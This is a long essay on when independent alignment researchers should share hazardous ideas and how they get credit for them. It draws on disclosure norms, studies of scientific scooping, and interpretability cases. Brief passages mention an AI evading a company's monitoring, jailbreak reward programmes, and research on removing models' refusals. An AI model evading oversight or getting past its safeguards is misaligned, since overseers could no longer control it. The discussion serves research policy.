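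There is an exception for anything you already knew or later work out for yourself. Otherwise, a stranger could stop you from discussing a familiar subject, such as birds, by telling you it was hazardous. Colleagues can still confide in you fairly safely, because telling you an idea doesn't make you any more likely to spread it than you were before.

It can be hard to tell whether you found something independently. A hint may steer you towards an experiment you would otherwise have skipped, and you may have forgotten the hint by the time you get the result. One commenter suggested treating independence as a matter of degree, so that if you would have found the idea on your own a week later, you owe your colleague a week's silence. This is fairer than a yes or no, but you have to guess when you would have had an idea you have already heard.

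Another reader objected that the rule would let the most worried person decide for everyone. If Alice described her own research and Bob, who had nothing to do with it, thought it was dangerous, everyone who heard Alice would have to keep quiet. The rule's proposer replied that only the person who told you the idea can oblige you to keep it secret. The reader was happy with that version, but thought it added little to the ordinary courtesy of not repeating what someone wouldn't want repeated.

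Even under the narrower rule, an anxious colleague who talks a lot has some power over listeners, because each conversation gives them another subject to avoid. A listener can reduce the problem by asking about conditions before hearing the idea.

### Borrowing from computer security

Computer security has a well-established way of handling dangerous information, called coordinated disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker privately. The maker releases a fix to users, and then the finder publishes the details and gets the credit. If the maker does nothing, the finder can still publish after a deadline, which gives the maker a reason to hurry.

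MadHatter (2023), in *My Mental Model of Infohazards*, argued that nothing can be very dangerous if everyone knows how it works. In the comments, MadHatter proposed treating hazardous knowledge like a software flaw, and gave 90 days as the usual disclosure deadline. MadHatter reasoned that every dangerous process has some difficult step that governments can regulate once they know about it.

The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes replied with the example of a biologist who discovers an easy way to cause a deadly pandemic. Health officials would say they had been working on pandemic defences for decades and wouldn't finish soon. Publishing after 90 days would help anyone who wanted to kill people, but nobody would be better protected than on the first day. Byrnes thought the right deadline was "Infinity". MadHatter eventually conceded most of the point by settling on 90 days "plus or minus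 a few decades".

Ines's method is far less deadly than the biologist's discovery, but it is more like that discovery than like a software flaw, because nobody can issue a fix for the fact that training could be cheaper. It is also unclear whom she should tell. The AI companies would be the nearest thing to a software maker, and she worries about what they would do with the method. MadHatter, who had a similar problem with government, didn't know which American agency was responsible for AI risk and guessed the National Security Agency.

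Some alignment research fits the security model much better. If Ines had found a way for an AI to evade one company's monitoring, the company could change the monitoring and she could publish afterwards.

Setting a review date might still help her with the training method. It would remind her to check whether companies had found the method themselves, in which case publishing would do less harm, though it wouldn't force anyone to fix anything. Conjecture's policy also says that a secret is easier to keep for one month than for ten years.

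### The unilateralist's curse

A careful researcher also has to consider what other careful researchers might do. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) considered situations in which several well-meaning people can each take a step that affects all the others, but may disagree about whether to take it. If each person acts on their own judgement, somebody will take the step more often than is best. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse.

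Suppose five researchers have each discovered the same harmful idea. Each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe, and anyone who thinks it safe will post it. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so there is a 41% chance that at least one of them posts it. With twenty researchers, the chance rises to 88%. This can happen even if none of them is reckless, because one person's mistake is enough to release the idea, whatever the others decide.

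These figures hold if the five make their mistakes independently. If they have all read the same forum posts and reason in the same way, they will tend to be right or wrong together. In the extreme case they behave like one person, and the chance of release falls back to 10%. Alignment researchers who share a forum and a set of favourite arguments are probably somewhere in between.

As a remedy, Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which discourages people from acting alone in such cases. Conjecture's requirement that everyone on a project agree is a strict version of this principle. On a five-person project, all five would have to make the same mistake, which has a one in 100,000 chance of happening if their mistakes are independent.

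But requiring unanimity makes it just as easy to block a good idea. If each of the five also has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a safe idea dangerous, there is a 41% chance that at least one will block it. A majority vote would bring both kinds of mistake below 1%, again assuming independence. Unanimity therefore makes sense only if releasing a harmful idea is far worse than losing a useful one. Conjecture believed this about capabilities, but a researcher with a modest conceptual idea has less reason to believe it.

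The forum rule does little about the unilateralist's curse when people discover an idea separately. It binds those who heard the idea from a worried colleague, but each of the five researchers found it alone, so the exception for independent discovery leaves them all free to post. They may not know that the others exist. Someone about to publish a fairly obvious idea could ask why nobody has done so already. Others may have thought it too dangerous, but they may equally have tried it and found that it didn't work, or nobody else may have thought of it, so silence is weak evidence that the idea is dangerous.

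### Deciding alone

The formal channels for private reports are mostly for flaws in existing models. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with concrete ways to report jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Both run reward programmes for jailbreaks that produce help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company must accept the researcher into the programme, and the researcher must sign a non-disclosure agreement. The company grades the report against criteria that the researcher can't see, and the researcher may not discuss the report elsewhere without permission. Researchers who are turned away or refuse to sign have no safe way to tell the developers directly.

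Even if such a programme accepted ideas like Ines's, she would be handing the method to a company she is afraid of helping, and she might never be able to publish it and get the credit.

Policy researchers have suggested that AI companies set up review boards of safety and security staff to assess catastrophic risks before publication. They also suggest that companies keep sensitive findings in private, time-stamped archives. This would mainly help people who already work at those companies. Ines could prove the date of her work by herself with a hash commitment, a published digital fingerprint of a hidden text, but this wouldn't help her decide whether to release it.

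*An alignment journal coming soon* describes a planned journal that would pay its reviewers, which might give outsiders access to skilled readers. But authors normally submit a paper after deciding to publish it, and Ines needs advice before making that decision.

For most people working alone, private review means finding a few readers. A fellowship can supply a mentor, who could do some of the coordinator's job. In 2022, Conjecture also ran Refine, an incubator for independent alignment researchers. Its five participants mostly valued being immersed in the field, but Conjecture had no plans for a second group.

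Suppose Ines finds two readers, and the three of them decide by majority vote. If each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a harmful idea safe, the majority will be wrong about 2.8% of the time, compared with 10% for Ines alone. But each reader could also leak the method. If each is 95% likely to keep it secret, the chance that a harmful idea gets out through a bad vote or a leak is about 12%, which is worse than if she had asked nobody. If each is 99% likely to keep it secret, the chance is about 5%.

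The probabilities are invented, and a leak to one friend usually does less damage than a paper. The vote would also make Ines less likely to bury a harmless idea, even if her readers are a little indiscreet. Still, the example suggests that she should choose a couple of very discreet people over a larger group of acquaintances. She should also ask for their opinions separately, because readers who have heard one another's views no longer make independent mistakes.

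A researcher can start by telling readers what the method does without explaining how it works. A reader who knows, for example, that it cuts the cost of training a small model by a third can already say a lot about how much companies would want it. This carries some risk, because learning that such a saving is possible might prompt someone to look for it.

Her readers will find it much harder to say whether companies already use something similar. The engineers who train models at those companies know, but their employers may forbid them to answer, and Conjecture listed capabilities engineers among the riskiest people to talk to.

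## How much does it cost a scientist to be beaten to publication?

Ines also fears that a larger team will publish her result first. Whether that is a good reason to keep quiet depends partly on how much a scientist loses by publishing second.

Economists have usually assumed that the winner of a scientific race gets all the credit, but few have tested this. Two papers on the same question are seldom similar enough to compare, and a team that loses may abandon its project and leave no paper to count. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, avoided both problems by studying structural biology, where an archive records finished work whether or not anyone publishes it.

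### Finding the races

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. They usually crystallize a protein, fire X-rays at the crystals and build a model that fits the resulting pattern. Each protein has one correct structure, so a second paper on the same protein mostly confirms the first.

Structural biologists upload their results to the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of more than 150,000 structures. Most journals require this before publication. The archive records the date of the deposit but keeps the structure hidden, even from the journal's reviewers, until the paper comes out, usually two to six months later. If no paper appears within a year, the archive releases the structure.

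Hill and Stein use these dates to identify races. They count team A as scooping team B if A's structure of the same or a very similar protein becomes public after B has deposited its own structure but before B's is public. B must have finished without seeing A's structure, so B would probably have been first if A hadn't existed.

A team at Leiden University collected its data on one protein complex in February 2012, seven months before a team at the University of California, Irvine. But Irvine deposited its structure on 27 March 2013, a week before Leiden did, and made it public that June, while Leiden's paper was still under review. Irvine's paper appeared in *Science* and received 52 citations in five years, compared with 39 for Leiden's paper in the less prestigious *Journal of Molecular Biology*.

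Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017. They involved 3,279 projects, about 5% of the 67,297 in the sample.

The comparison is fair only if the winners weren't better scientists to begin with. Winners were somewhat more likely to come from a top-50 university (28%, against 22% of losers), but the two groups' data were almost equal in quality. Adjusting for the teams' backgrounds and track records barely changed the results.

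### The price of second place

Losing teams were 2.6 percentage points less likely to publish than winning teams, 88% of which published. They were also six points less likely to publish in one of the field's ten leading journals, where 32% of winners did. Over five years, the losers' papers received 21% fewer citations, or about 23 for every 29 that a winner received, so the loser still got 44% of the pair's citations.

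Losing teams were cited less mostly because of the journals their papers appeared in. When both teams published in a ranked journal, the loser received 16% fewer citations, but only 4% fewer after Hill and Stein controlled for the journal. Editors of leading journals seem reluctant to take a result that somebody else has just published, while readers appear to care much less about who published first.

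Losing teams whose structures came out within a month of the winner's had no measurable citation loss, but for those about eight months behind, the loss reached 50%. Some of the slower teams may have had weaker projects, so delay may not explain the whole difference.

Reputation mattered about as much as being first. When two similarly well-known teams raced, the first to publish got about 55% of their combined citations. A well-known team that beat a lesser-known one got 65%, but a lesser-known team that beat a well-known one got only 46%, less than its rival.

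Losing a single race had a surprisingly large effect on careers. In the following five years, the losers' other work received 20% fewer citations than the winners'. For novices, who had been publishing for seven years or less, the difference was 34%. About 41% of the novices who lost published anything else in the life sciences during that time, compared with 47% of those who won. The citation figures include people who stopped publishing, which may account for part of the difference. After ten years the effects were smaller and too uncertain to conclude much.

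All these teams had nearly finished when they were beaten. Hill and Stein also looked at teams that had collected their X-ray data but were still working on the structure when a rival's version came out. These teams took 1.4 years longer to get from data to deposit than the teams beaten late. They often added more structures to the paper and wrote more about what the protein does, but still received 28% fewer citations than the winners. Teams that gave up at this stage never deposited a structure, so they are missing from the data and the loss from being beaten early could be larger.

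The figures also compare losers with winners, so they don't measure how either would have done without a rival. A winner may lose some citations to the second paper, and if so, the beaten team loses more than 21% of the citations it would have had without a competitor.

### What scientists expect to lose

Hill and Stein then asked structural biologists what they expected to happen. In September 2019 they emailed 8,984 authors and received 822 replies. The biologists imagined that they had just finished a very promising project and estimated the chance that someone would scoop it before publication. Next, they imagined that a rival had published the result in *Science* and estimated how many citations their own paper would receive if the rival's received 100.

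The average answer was 41, a loss of 59%. The measured loss was 21%, so the biologists expected to lose almost three times as much as losing teams did.

The imaginary project was better than average, and the rival beat it unusually early, so Hill and Stein also picked out the real races that most resembled it.

| | Biologists' average estimate | All projects | Projects most like the imaginary one |
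|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being scooped before publication | 27% | 3% | 8% |
| Chance of publishing after being scooped | 67% | 85% | 98% |
| Citations lost, compared with the winner | 59% | 21% | 14% |

The fairer comparison makes the biologists look even more pessimistic about citations, but less pessimistic about the chance of being scooped. Multiplying that chance by the share of citations lost gives a rough expected loss for a finished project. This is about 16% of its citations using the biologists' estimates and about 1% using the closest real figures.

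Some of this difference may come from the definition of a scoop. The biologists may have been thinking of any paper that overlapped with theirs, while Hill and Stein counted only matching structures. Only 9% of the people they contacted replied, and those who worry most about scooping may have been the most eager to answer. But the bias would have to be large to explain a difference of this size.

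### Rushing

An exaggerated fear of being beaten to publication can still change how scientists work. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) investigated whether competition makes scientists hurry and do worse research.

They expected the most competition over proteins likely to attract the most attention. To identify these, they predicted how highly each structure's paper would rank for citations in its first three years, using facts a scientist would know before starting, such as the type of protein, the organism it came from and how many papers already discussed it. A "high-potential" structure is at the 90th percentile of these predictions, and a "low-potential" structure is at the 10th. The measure is rough, since the predictions explained only about 18% of the variation in papers' actual citation ranks.

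About 10% of high-potential structures were in a race, compared with 6% of low-potential ones. Scientists also took about two and a half months less to deposit the high-potential structures after collecting their data, an 11% reduction from the usual 1.8 years.

High-potential structures scored 0.7 standard deviations lower on a quality index that Hill and Stein built from three standard measures: how detailed the X-ray data were, how well the model fitted data set aside for testing, and how much of the molecule was bent at implausible angles. If the scores follow a bell curve, that is a drop from the middle to the bottom quarter.

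Important proteins may just be harder to solve. Adjusting for their size made little difference, but size is only part of what makes a protein difficult. Hill and Stein therefore looked at structural genomics groups, publicly funded teams whose job is to map as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups have much less reason to race, since they write papers about only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other scientists.

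The structural genomics groups spent slightly longer on high-potential proteins. The quality of their work also fell as potential rose, but less steeply than other teams' did. Hill and Stein treat the difference between the two kinds of team as the effect of competition. By that estimate, competition made high-potential work more than four months faster and 0.4 standard deviations worse. They consider the quality figure conservative because the structural genomics groups may also feel some pressure to publish.

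Other teams later made up about three-quarters of the lost quality, but they usually had to repeat the experiment, because adding detail to a structure takes new crystals and new data. Hill and Stein estimate that these improvements have cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. About 35% of the original structures from ordinary teams also missed a common threshold of detail for designing drugs.

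Hill and Stein also randomly told 309 structural biologists that a rival on an imaginary project was either very unlikely or very likely. Those told a rival was very likely said they would finish in 11 months, compared with 17 months for the others. They also planned slightly fewer checks, scoring 3.4% lower on a list that included repeating key experiments and proofreading the paper. Researchers in nine other fields, from ecology to optics, also said they would work faster if a rival was likely, and in most fields they said they would check less. These are only statements about imaginary projects, but they make it less likely that rushing is limited to protein research.

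### Keeping quiet

Other scientists respond to competition by saying less. In 1966 the sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 academic scientists in six fields. According to Hill and Stein, nearly two-thirds said they had been scooped at least once, and a third were moderately to very concerned about being scooped on their current work.

The two-thirds figure is compatible with a 3% risk per project because a career contains many projects. At 3% each, a scientist would have about a two-thirds chance of being beaten at least once in 36 projects. Hagstrom's respondents could also count being beaten at earlier stages, which the 3% figure excludes.

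*For Money or Glory?* (Hong and Walsh, 2008) compared Hagstrom's answers with a 1998 survey of 399 scientists, using the three fields that appeared in both. The share who were at least slightly worried about being beaten rose from 64% to 74%. The share who did not feel safe discussing their current research with everyone doing similar work rose from 49% to 72%. The increase was largest among experimental biologists, from 55% to 87%.

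In the 1998 survey, the best predictor of secrecy was worry about being beaten. Scientists one step higher on the scale of worry had roughly twice the odds of giving a more secretive answer. Holding patents made no clear difference. Scientists with industry funding were more secretive, but those who worked directly with industry researchers were, if anything, more open. Women were more secretive than men, and Hong and Walsh suggest that women's less secure position in science made them more careful about losing credit. The survey can't show that worry causes secrecy, since a scientist with a valuable result has reason both to worry and to keep quiet.

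Secrecy stops a rival from copying an idea, but not from having it independently. In Hill and Stein's 2019 survey, 80% of structural biologists said they rarely or never shared a paper before journal publication. The losers in the archive were mostly beaten by people who had never seen their work. If the teams had talked earlier, they might have joined forces or divided the problem.

### What carries over to alignment

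None of these studies surveyed alignment researchers, so applying their results to independent alignment research is an inference. Some differences between Ines's situation and those studied suggest that being scooped would hurt Ines more than the results indicate, and others suggest it would hurt less.

The biggest difference is how much depends on one result. Experienced scientists who won races published an average of 62 other papers in the next five years, and novices who won published about four. Ines has one result and two months of funding left. Getting 79% as many citations as a rival paper over five years won't help her if a funder decides next month that her work is no longer new. The larger losses among novices also suggest that people without an established record have more to fear. But a funder who knows the field might be impressed that Ines matched a much larger team on a $30,000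 grant.

Ines would have to convince the funder that she hadn't copied the work published first. A structural biologist who comes second can point to an archive record showing that their structure was deposited before the rival's became public. Alignment has no such shared archive, and if Ines has told almost nobody about her method, she has little other evidence that she developed it independently. Keeping the method secret to protect her credit could therefore make it harder for her to claim any.

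Even if Ines publishes first, she may not get most of the attention. Lesser-known teams in structural biology received 46% of the citations when they beat a well-known team and 35% when they lost to one. If alignment works similarly, coming first would help her, but less than she might hope. The lesser-known biologists also had laboratories and colleagues, so someone with no institution might do worse.

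Journal rank would probably matter less to Ines. Editors' decisions accounted for most of the citation loss in structural biology, but she can post a preprint or a forum article without persuading an editor that it is new. She would still need to be quick, because AI moves so fast that an eight-month delay could hurt her more than it would a biologist.

Alignment problems also tend to be less sharply defined than working out the shape of a protein. Two teams working on the same problem may use different models, methods and tests, so a second paper can still add something. If another team published a similar way of choosing training examples, Ines could test where it fails or whether it works on other kinds of model. The structural biologists who lost early did something similar by expanding their papers, but that took them more than a year, and Ines doesn't have that long.

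It is less clear whether alignment researchers rush in the same way. Hill and Stein expect competition to damage quality where scientists agree on which projects are promising, lose a lot by being beaten, and produce good work through steady effort. Alignment researchers disagree about which problems matter, so fewer of them may race for the same result. A conceptual breakthrough may also come suddenly, so an extra four months might not improve it. But Ines's method depends on experiments, and she could easily skip a second training run or a test on a larger model to publish sooner. Structural biologists can look up how well a model fits its data, but many alignment claims have no agreed measure of quality, so her readers might not notice if her work was less careful.

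## What happened when several groups reached the same alignment result?

Alignment research has no equivalent of the Protein Data Bank, so nobody can count how often two teams race to the same result. The evidence comes from a handful of cases that the researchers involved have described in papers and forum threads. The best documented case involves sparse autoencoders, a method for working out what the numbers inside a language model represent. In autumn 2023, two teams published very similar papers about the method within weeks of each other. One was a five-person team with a few grants and donated computing power, and the other was a team of 24 at Anthropic.

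### What a sparse autoencoder does

A language model processes text as long lists of numbers called activations. In some parts of the model, each number is the output of one artificial neuron. Many neurons respond to several different things, which makes them harder to interpret. Anthropic's paper *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A likely cause is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts, or features, than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons.

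A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that tries to recover the features. It takes a list of activations *x*, converts it into a (usually longer) list *c* giving the strength of each feature, and then uses *c* to build a copy of the original, *x̂*. Training makes this quantity as small as possible:

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *α*‖*c*‖₁

The first part measures how far the copy is from the original. The second part adds up the feature strengths and multiplies the total by *α*, which penalizes the network for every feature it uses. Training therefore favors accurate copies that use only a few features at a time, and people can often tell what those features mean. In an example from *Explaining "Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders"* (2023), a model answers "prince" because its activations contain 2 units of "royal", 0.5 of "male" and 3 of "young".

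### One forum post and two papers

In 2022 Anthropic published *Toy Models of Superposition*, which suggested a broad family of techniques called dictionary learning as one way to deal with superposition. That December, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge (2022) posted *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* on the Alignment Forum. They had tested a very simple version of dictionary learning on artificial data, which they built from features they chose themselves so that they could check the results. To their slight surprise, the autoencoder found the right features. Their results on a real language model were inconclusive, but they posted anyway so that other people could start using the method.

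All three worked at Conjecture, which had elaborate secrecy rules and kept their code proprietary. Before posting, they got comments from four people, including Trenton Bricken, who was later first author on Anthropic's paper.

The three authors had little time to continue. On 30 April 2023 they posted slides as *A small update to the Sparse Coding interim research report*. On 2 June two outsiders, Hoagy Cunningham and Logan Smith, released their own version of the artificial-data experiment in *Replication: Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, with code that anyone could use. They mentioned that Bricken, by then at Anthropic, had replicated it too.

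Cunningham, Smith and their collaborators kept posting findings on the forum that summer. In September, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) published the work as a preprint, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. They applied the method to two small public models, and a typical training run took less than an hour on a single chip. They then had OpenAI's models describe each feature and use the description to predict when the feature would be active. The predictions were better for these features than for single neurons or features from older techniques, although the advantage almost disappeared in the last layer. One author had a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, another had one from the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, and MATS supported a third. Sharkey, who had moved to Apollo Research, supervised the project and was a co-author.

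Anthropic's paper came out on 4 October. Bricken and colleagues studied a tiny one-layer model, but they trained their autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors, compared with 5 to 50 million for the smaller team, and looked for up to 131,072 features.

One forum reader called this a period of multiple discovery, in which many teams race for easy results and no single team matters. On that view, if one person keeps an idea secret, someone else will soon find it, so *q* in the earlier inequality is close to 1. But this case is weak evidence for that view, because the teams weren't independent. Both teams had read the same forum post, and Bricken had seen it before it was published.

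Sharkey gave a more useful estimate about a year later, guessing that the post had brought this line of research forward by between 0.1 and 4 months. Sharkey co-wrote the post, and the range is wide. But even if the top of the range is about right, somebody else would have had the idea fairly soon.

### Who credited whom

Both teams credited the forum post. Cunningham and colleagues wrote that it had motivated their work. Anthropic's paper wasn't out yet, so they couldn't cite it, but they thanked Adam Jermyn, one of its main contributors, for feedback on a draft.

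Bricken and colleagues were unusually generous in crediting Sharkey and colleagues. They wrote that the smaller team "deserve credit" for concentrating on sparse autoencoders, which Anthropic had been exploring as only one of several approaches. They also called the team's work a "parallel investigation by our colleagues", discussed each of its forum posts and thanked four of its five authors by name.

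Three days after Anthropic's paper appeared, a member of the smaller team posted a comparison of the two teams' work. The writer treated the overlap as a form of replication and reported that both teams had been pleased to find the other working on something similar. The post also listed differences. For example, the smaller team had studied the stream of information that passes between a model's layers, while Anthropic had studied neurons inside a layer. These differences make the agreement more informative, because the method worked on different parts of different models.

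The smaller team still published at a leading machine-learning conference the year after Anthropic's paper. Nobody seems to have lost much by sharing early. But the people involved already knew one another, and an unknown author might not have received such careful acknowledgements.

Later readers were less careful. One, reviewing the forum post for LessWrong's annual review, got the papers in the wrong order and took the earlier work for a reproduction of Anthropic's. After Sharkey pointed out the dates, the reviewer apologised and was "more impressed" with the post. The mistake favoured the famous company, and Sharkey could correct it only because the review was public and the post was dated.

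Academic papers vary in whether they cite the forum post. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveys 138 studies. Its introduction credits the two 2023 papers with establishing the method's usefulness in modern language models but doesn't mention the post. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) cites the post beside both papers, so academics can find and cite it.

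The method is still in use in 2026, and Anthropic described it as a valuable tool in its June *Circuits Updates* (2026). But the company's interpretability team has moved away from its old goal of breaking models down into components and towards work that could help with safety within 18 months, according to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026).

Sharkey thought the two papers partly vindicated Conjecture's practice at the time of publishing "quick, scrappy results", which others had criticised. Sharkey also had some regrets about the post. It scaled the penalty incorrectly, which made good settings harder to find until Smith noticed the mistake while working on the later paper. The post also suggested, with many caveats, that a very small model might contain more than 100,000 features, and Sharkey felt readers took the number too seriously.

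### The Othello result that stayed in a comment

In March 2024 a researcher posted a disappointing result on LessWrong from testing sparse autoencoders on OthelloGPT, a small language model that has learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. OthelloGPT makes a good test because researchers know it should be tracking the state of the board. The autoencoders found only 9 of the 180 features that describe the board.

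A member of another group commented that they had already tried much the same thing, training autoencoders with various sizes and penalties, and had found "extremely similar results". The group hadn't written up its work and, after seeing the post, didn't think it needed to. The post's author was glad of the confirmation and suggested a short post listing only what the group had done differently, since readers had liked the comparison of the two sparse autoencoder papers.

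The group's decision to stop is understandable, since writing up an experiment takes weeks and someone else had just made their main point. But confirmation is especially valuable for a negative result, since a method can fail because it doesn't work or because somebody used it badly. Suppose each group independently had a 20% chance of making a mistake serious enough to explain the failure. The chance that both did would be only 4%, but someone who read the post and missed the comment would still have to allow for a 20% chance.

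The comment's phrase "extremely similar" also leaves out most of what readers can learn from a second experiment. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher outside Anthropic, replicated part of Anthropic's paper, and Bricken and colleagues published a summary of the replication beneath the paper. The main results held up, but more than half of the features in Nanda's autoencoder hardly ever became active, and nearly all of these pointed in the same direction, which Nanda couldn't interpret. Nanda also released the trained autoencoders and a tutorial.

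Unlike structural biologists, alignment researchers have no archive that will eventually release their results for them. Few have much reason to publish a replication themselves, since it adds little to a grant application. This may be part of why Navaie found no independent replications cited in ten alignment papers. Some replications may exist in comment threads or on researchers' hard drives.

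### Two arguments over credit

The sparse autoencoder teams were happy to share credit, but researchers have been less friendly about credit for steering, which changes a model's behaviour by editing its activations while it runs. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) run a model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtract one set of activations from the other. They then add the difference, called a steering vector, to the activations for a new prompt. One model normally continued "I hate you because" with an insult, but continued it with a declaration of love when the steering vector was added.

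Alexander Turner and one co-author listed themselves as independent researchers. Their team first described its method for steering language models in a forum post. The team acknowledged that others had already steered models by adding vectors to their activations, but claimed to be the first to do so without a computational search for the right vector.

A machine-learning researcher complained in the comments that the post didn't properly compare its method with earlier work, especially *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, an academic paper from the previous December. That paper also used subtraction, but on a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Turner's team replied that their method was very different because it needed only a pair of prompts, while the paper's method required extra training. Another critic thought both methods were variations on one idea and that the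 team had "adapted some well-explored ideas" to a new use.

The dispute was about how different two methods must be before the second counts as new, and nobody accused Turner's team of copying. That question is much harder to settle than whether two protein structures match. Part of the complaint was a misunderstanding, because odd formatting had made the literature review look as if it ended after two papers when it cited 14. The team tidied the section and added a paragraph about the academic paper, so the argument improved the record.

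In the later preprint, Turner and colleagues take the term "steering vector" from a 2022 paper by Subramani and colleagues, and say Li and colleagues developed a similar method independently. They write that "representation engineering", a set of techniques from Andy Zou and colleagues, "followed our work". This could mean that Zou's team built on their work or only that it published later.

Zou was on the other side of a sharper dispute in 2024. A group posted on the forum that a single direction in a model's activations largely controls whether it refuses harmful requests. Zou and a co-author objected that the post didn't mention their October 2023 paper, which contained very similar experiments. They wrote that knowingly leaving out closely related work is generally considered plagiarism or citation misconduct, though they granted that the norms for blog posts are weaker.

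The post's authors answered that they had read the relevant section carefully beforehand and concluded that their findings were distinct. A researcher from outside the group agreed, noting that the new method removed refusals with much less damage to the model's other abilities. That researcher also had a claim to priority, since he or she had written what seemed to be the earliest post on using this kind of steering to change refusals. Zou disputed several of the supposed differences.

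The argument ended when a senior member of the group agreed that the earlier paper was highly relevant and promised to cite it. The objectors said fair coverage would settle the matter, and later added that the omission wasn't a big deal if the forum was a place for rough drafts. Readers had meanwhile voted their complaint down to −18.

### Why credit gets lost between forums and papers

Forum authors and academics often look for earlier work in different places. Academics usually start with a scholarly search engine and follow references from paper to paper, which rarely leads them to a forum post. Forum readers can also miss academic work. One critic of the steering post worried that most of its readers wouldn't know about the similar work on image models and would think the idea was newer than it was.

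Inconsistent names and incorrect dates also make it harder to establish who did what first. Bricken and colleagues credit one experiment to "lsgos", a forum username, which is of little use to its owner if a hiring committee doesn't know who that is. In the sparse autoencoder case, even people who used real names became harder to trace. The smaller team's preprint lists an author as Logan Riggs, but the conference version, by Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), lists the same person as Logan Smith and changes the author order. The preprint also dates the forum post to 2023, although the post went up in 2022 and one of its authors had supervised the preprint.

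Posts also appear without peer review, so forum commenters can ask for a missing citation but can't insist on it before publication, as a conference reviewer can. A LessWrong moderator suggested treating a post like a journal submission, with the comments as its review. This worked quite well for the steering post, but it depends on the right expert reading the post and being willing to argue in public.

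The two communities also disagree about when someone can claim an idea as their own. One of the academics in the steering argument explained that machine-learning researchers usually go by the date a full-length paper first appeared on arXiv. If short posts counted, people would rush out fragments to claim ideas before doing careful work. In the refusal dispute, the objectors argued that authors who ignore earlier work shouldn't expect others to cite them. Several forum users thought it was more important for people to be able to share unfinished research without a thorough literature review.

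If only full papers count, the work Sharkey, Braun and Millidge published in December 2022 isn't citable, even though two teams built on it. But counting every post would let an author claim a whole area with a few speculative paragraphs and leave the hard part to somebody else. For a researcher like Ines, a dated post with an experiment and a short list of related papers would probably satisfy most people on either side.

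### Hadfield-Menell and Habryka

Academics have also complained that the forums mistreat their ideas. Over five days on Twitter, the academic AI safety researcher Dylan Hadfield-Menell argued about this with Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong. Their main example was cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a mathematical framework that Hadfield-Menell developed with Stuart Russell and others. CIRL describes a person and a robot working together to satisfy the person's preferences, which the robot has to learn.

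Hadfield-Menell said CIRL was a precise language for analysing a class of alignment problems that can probably be solved. People from LessWrong had mistaken it for a proposed solution to all of alignment, attacked it for failing at that and made little effort to understand its purpose. Hadfield-Menell thought most professionally trained researchers who tried to engage with the community would have a similar experience, and mentioned an economist who had posted on LessWrong, received a discouraging response and apparently never worked on alignment again. Hadfield-Menell wouldn't identify the economist, so nobody could check the story.

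Habryka replied that LessWrong had hardly ignored CIRL, since the site had more than 100 posts and at least 500 comments about it, and Habryka had personally spent over 50 hours on it. Habryka thought critics were right to treat CIRL as a solution because Russell had publicly promoted it as something close to one. Habryka added that Hadfield-Menell had apparently never explained the paper's intended meaning on LessWrong. Hadfield-Menell answered that the paper made its meaning clear, that a co-author's public statements don't change what a paper means, and that explaining it in person to many people from LessWrong had been exhausting enough.

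Both accounts could be largely right. A hundred posts show that people paid attention, but all of them could repeat the same misunderstanding. Lawrence Chan, who had worked at Russell's research centre, agreed with parts of each account. Hadfield-Menell had explained the point to Chan several times, starting in about 2017, but Chan had never written it up. Another researcher had explained it on LessWrong, apparently without much effect. Chan thought that a lot of the centre's good thinking about CIRL had never reached people outside it, and partly blamed MIRI for treating the work uncharitably.

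An explanation that circulated mainly in conversation did little to correct what people were writing in public, although nobody in this argument kept a secret or doubted who had invented CIRL. Private sharing can fail this way even when the author badly wants people to understand.

These cases are all public because somebody had a dated post or paper to point to and was willing to argue about it. A researcher who recognised a privately shared idea in a company's paper might decide to say nothing. In the sparse autoencoder case, a large company explicitly credited a rough forum post within a year. But nobody knows how many people have lost credit without complaining, so we can't tell from these cases how often researchers get the credit they are due.

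## Can the law protect an alignment idea, and can an AI company take it?

A company can credit an independent researcher for an idea without paying them. Whether the researcher can demand money or stop the company from using the idea depends on copyright, patent and trade secret law, and on any contracts the researcher has signed. American law matters most because many of the leading AI companies are American.

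Suppose Ines starts a second project, a training method that makes a model report its uncertainty honestly. The model answers a question and gives a probability *s* that the answer is correct. Training then penalises it by (*s* − *o*)², where *o* is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. If a model gets 70% of some kind of question right, its average penalty is 0.21 when it reports 70% and 0.27 when it reports 95%, so training pushes it towards reporting 70%. Statisticians have used this formula, the Brier score, since 1950. Her new idea is to ask the model each question in several wordings and penalise it further if its stated confidence changes.

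### Copyright and patents

Copyright protects Ines's paper and code as soon as she writes them, but it doesn't protect the method. The US Copyright Act excludes any "idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation, concept, principle, or discovery". So a company can read her paper and write its own code without owing her anything. Conjecture kept its sparse autoencoder code proprietary, but two outsiders released their own version within six months of Conjecture's forum post.

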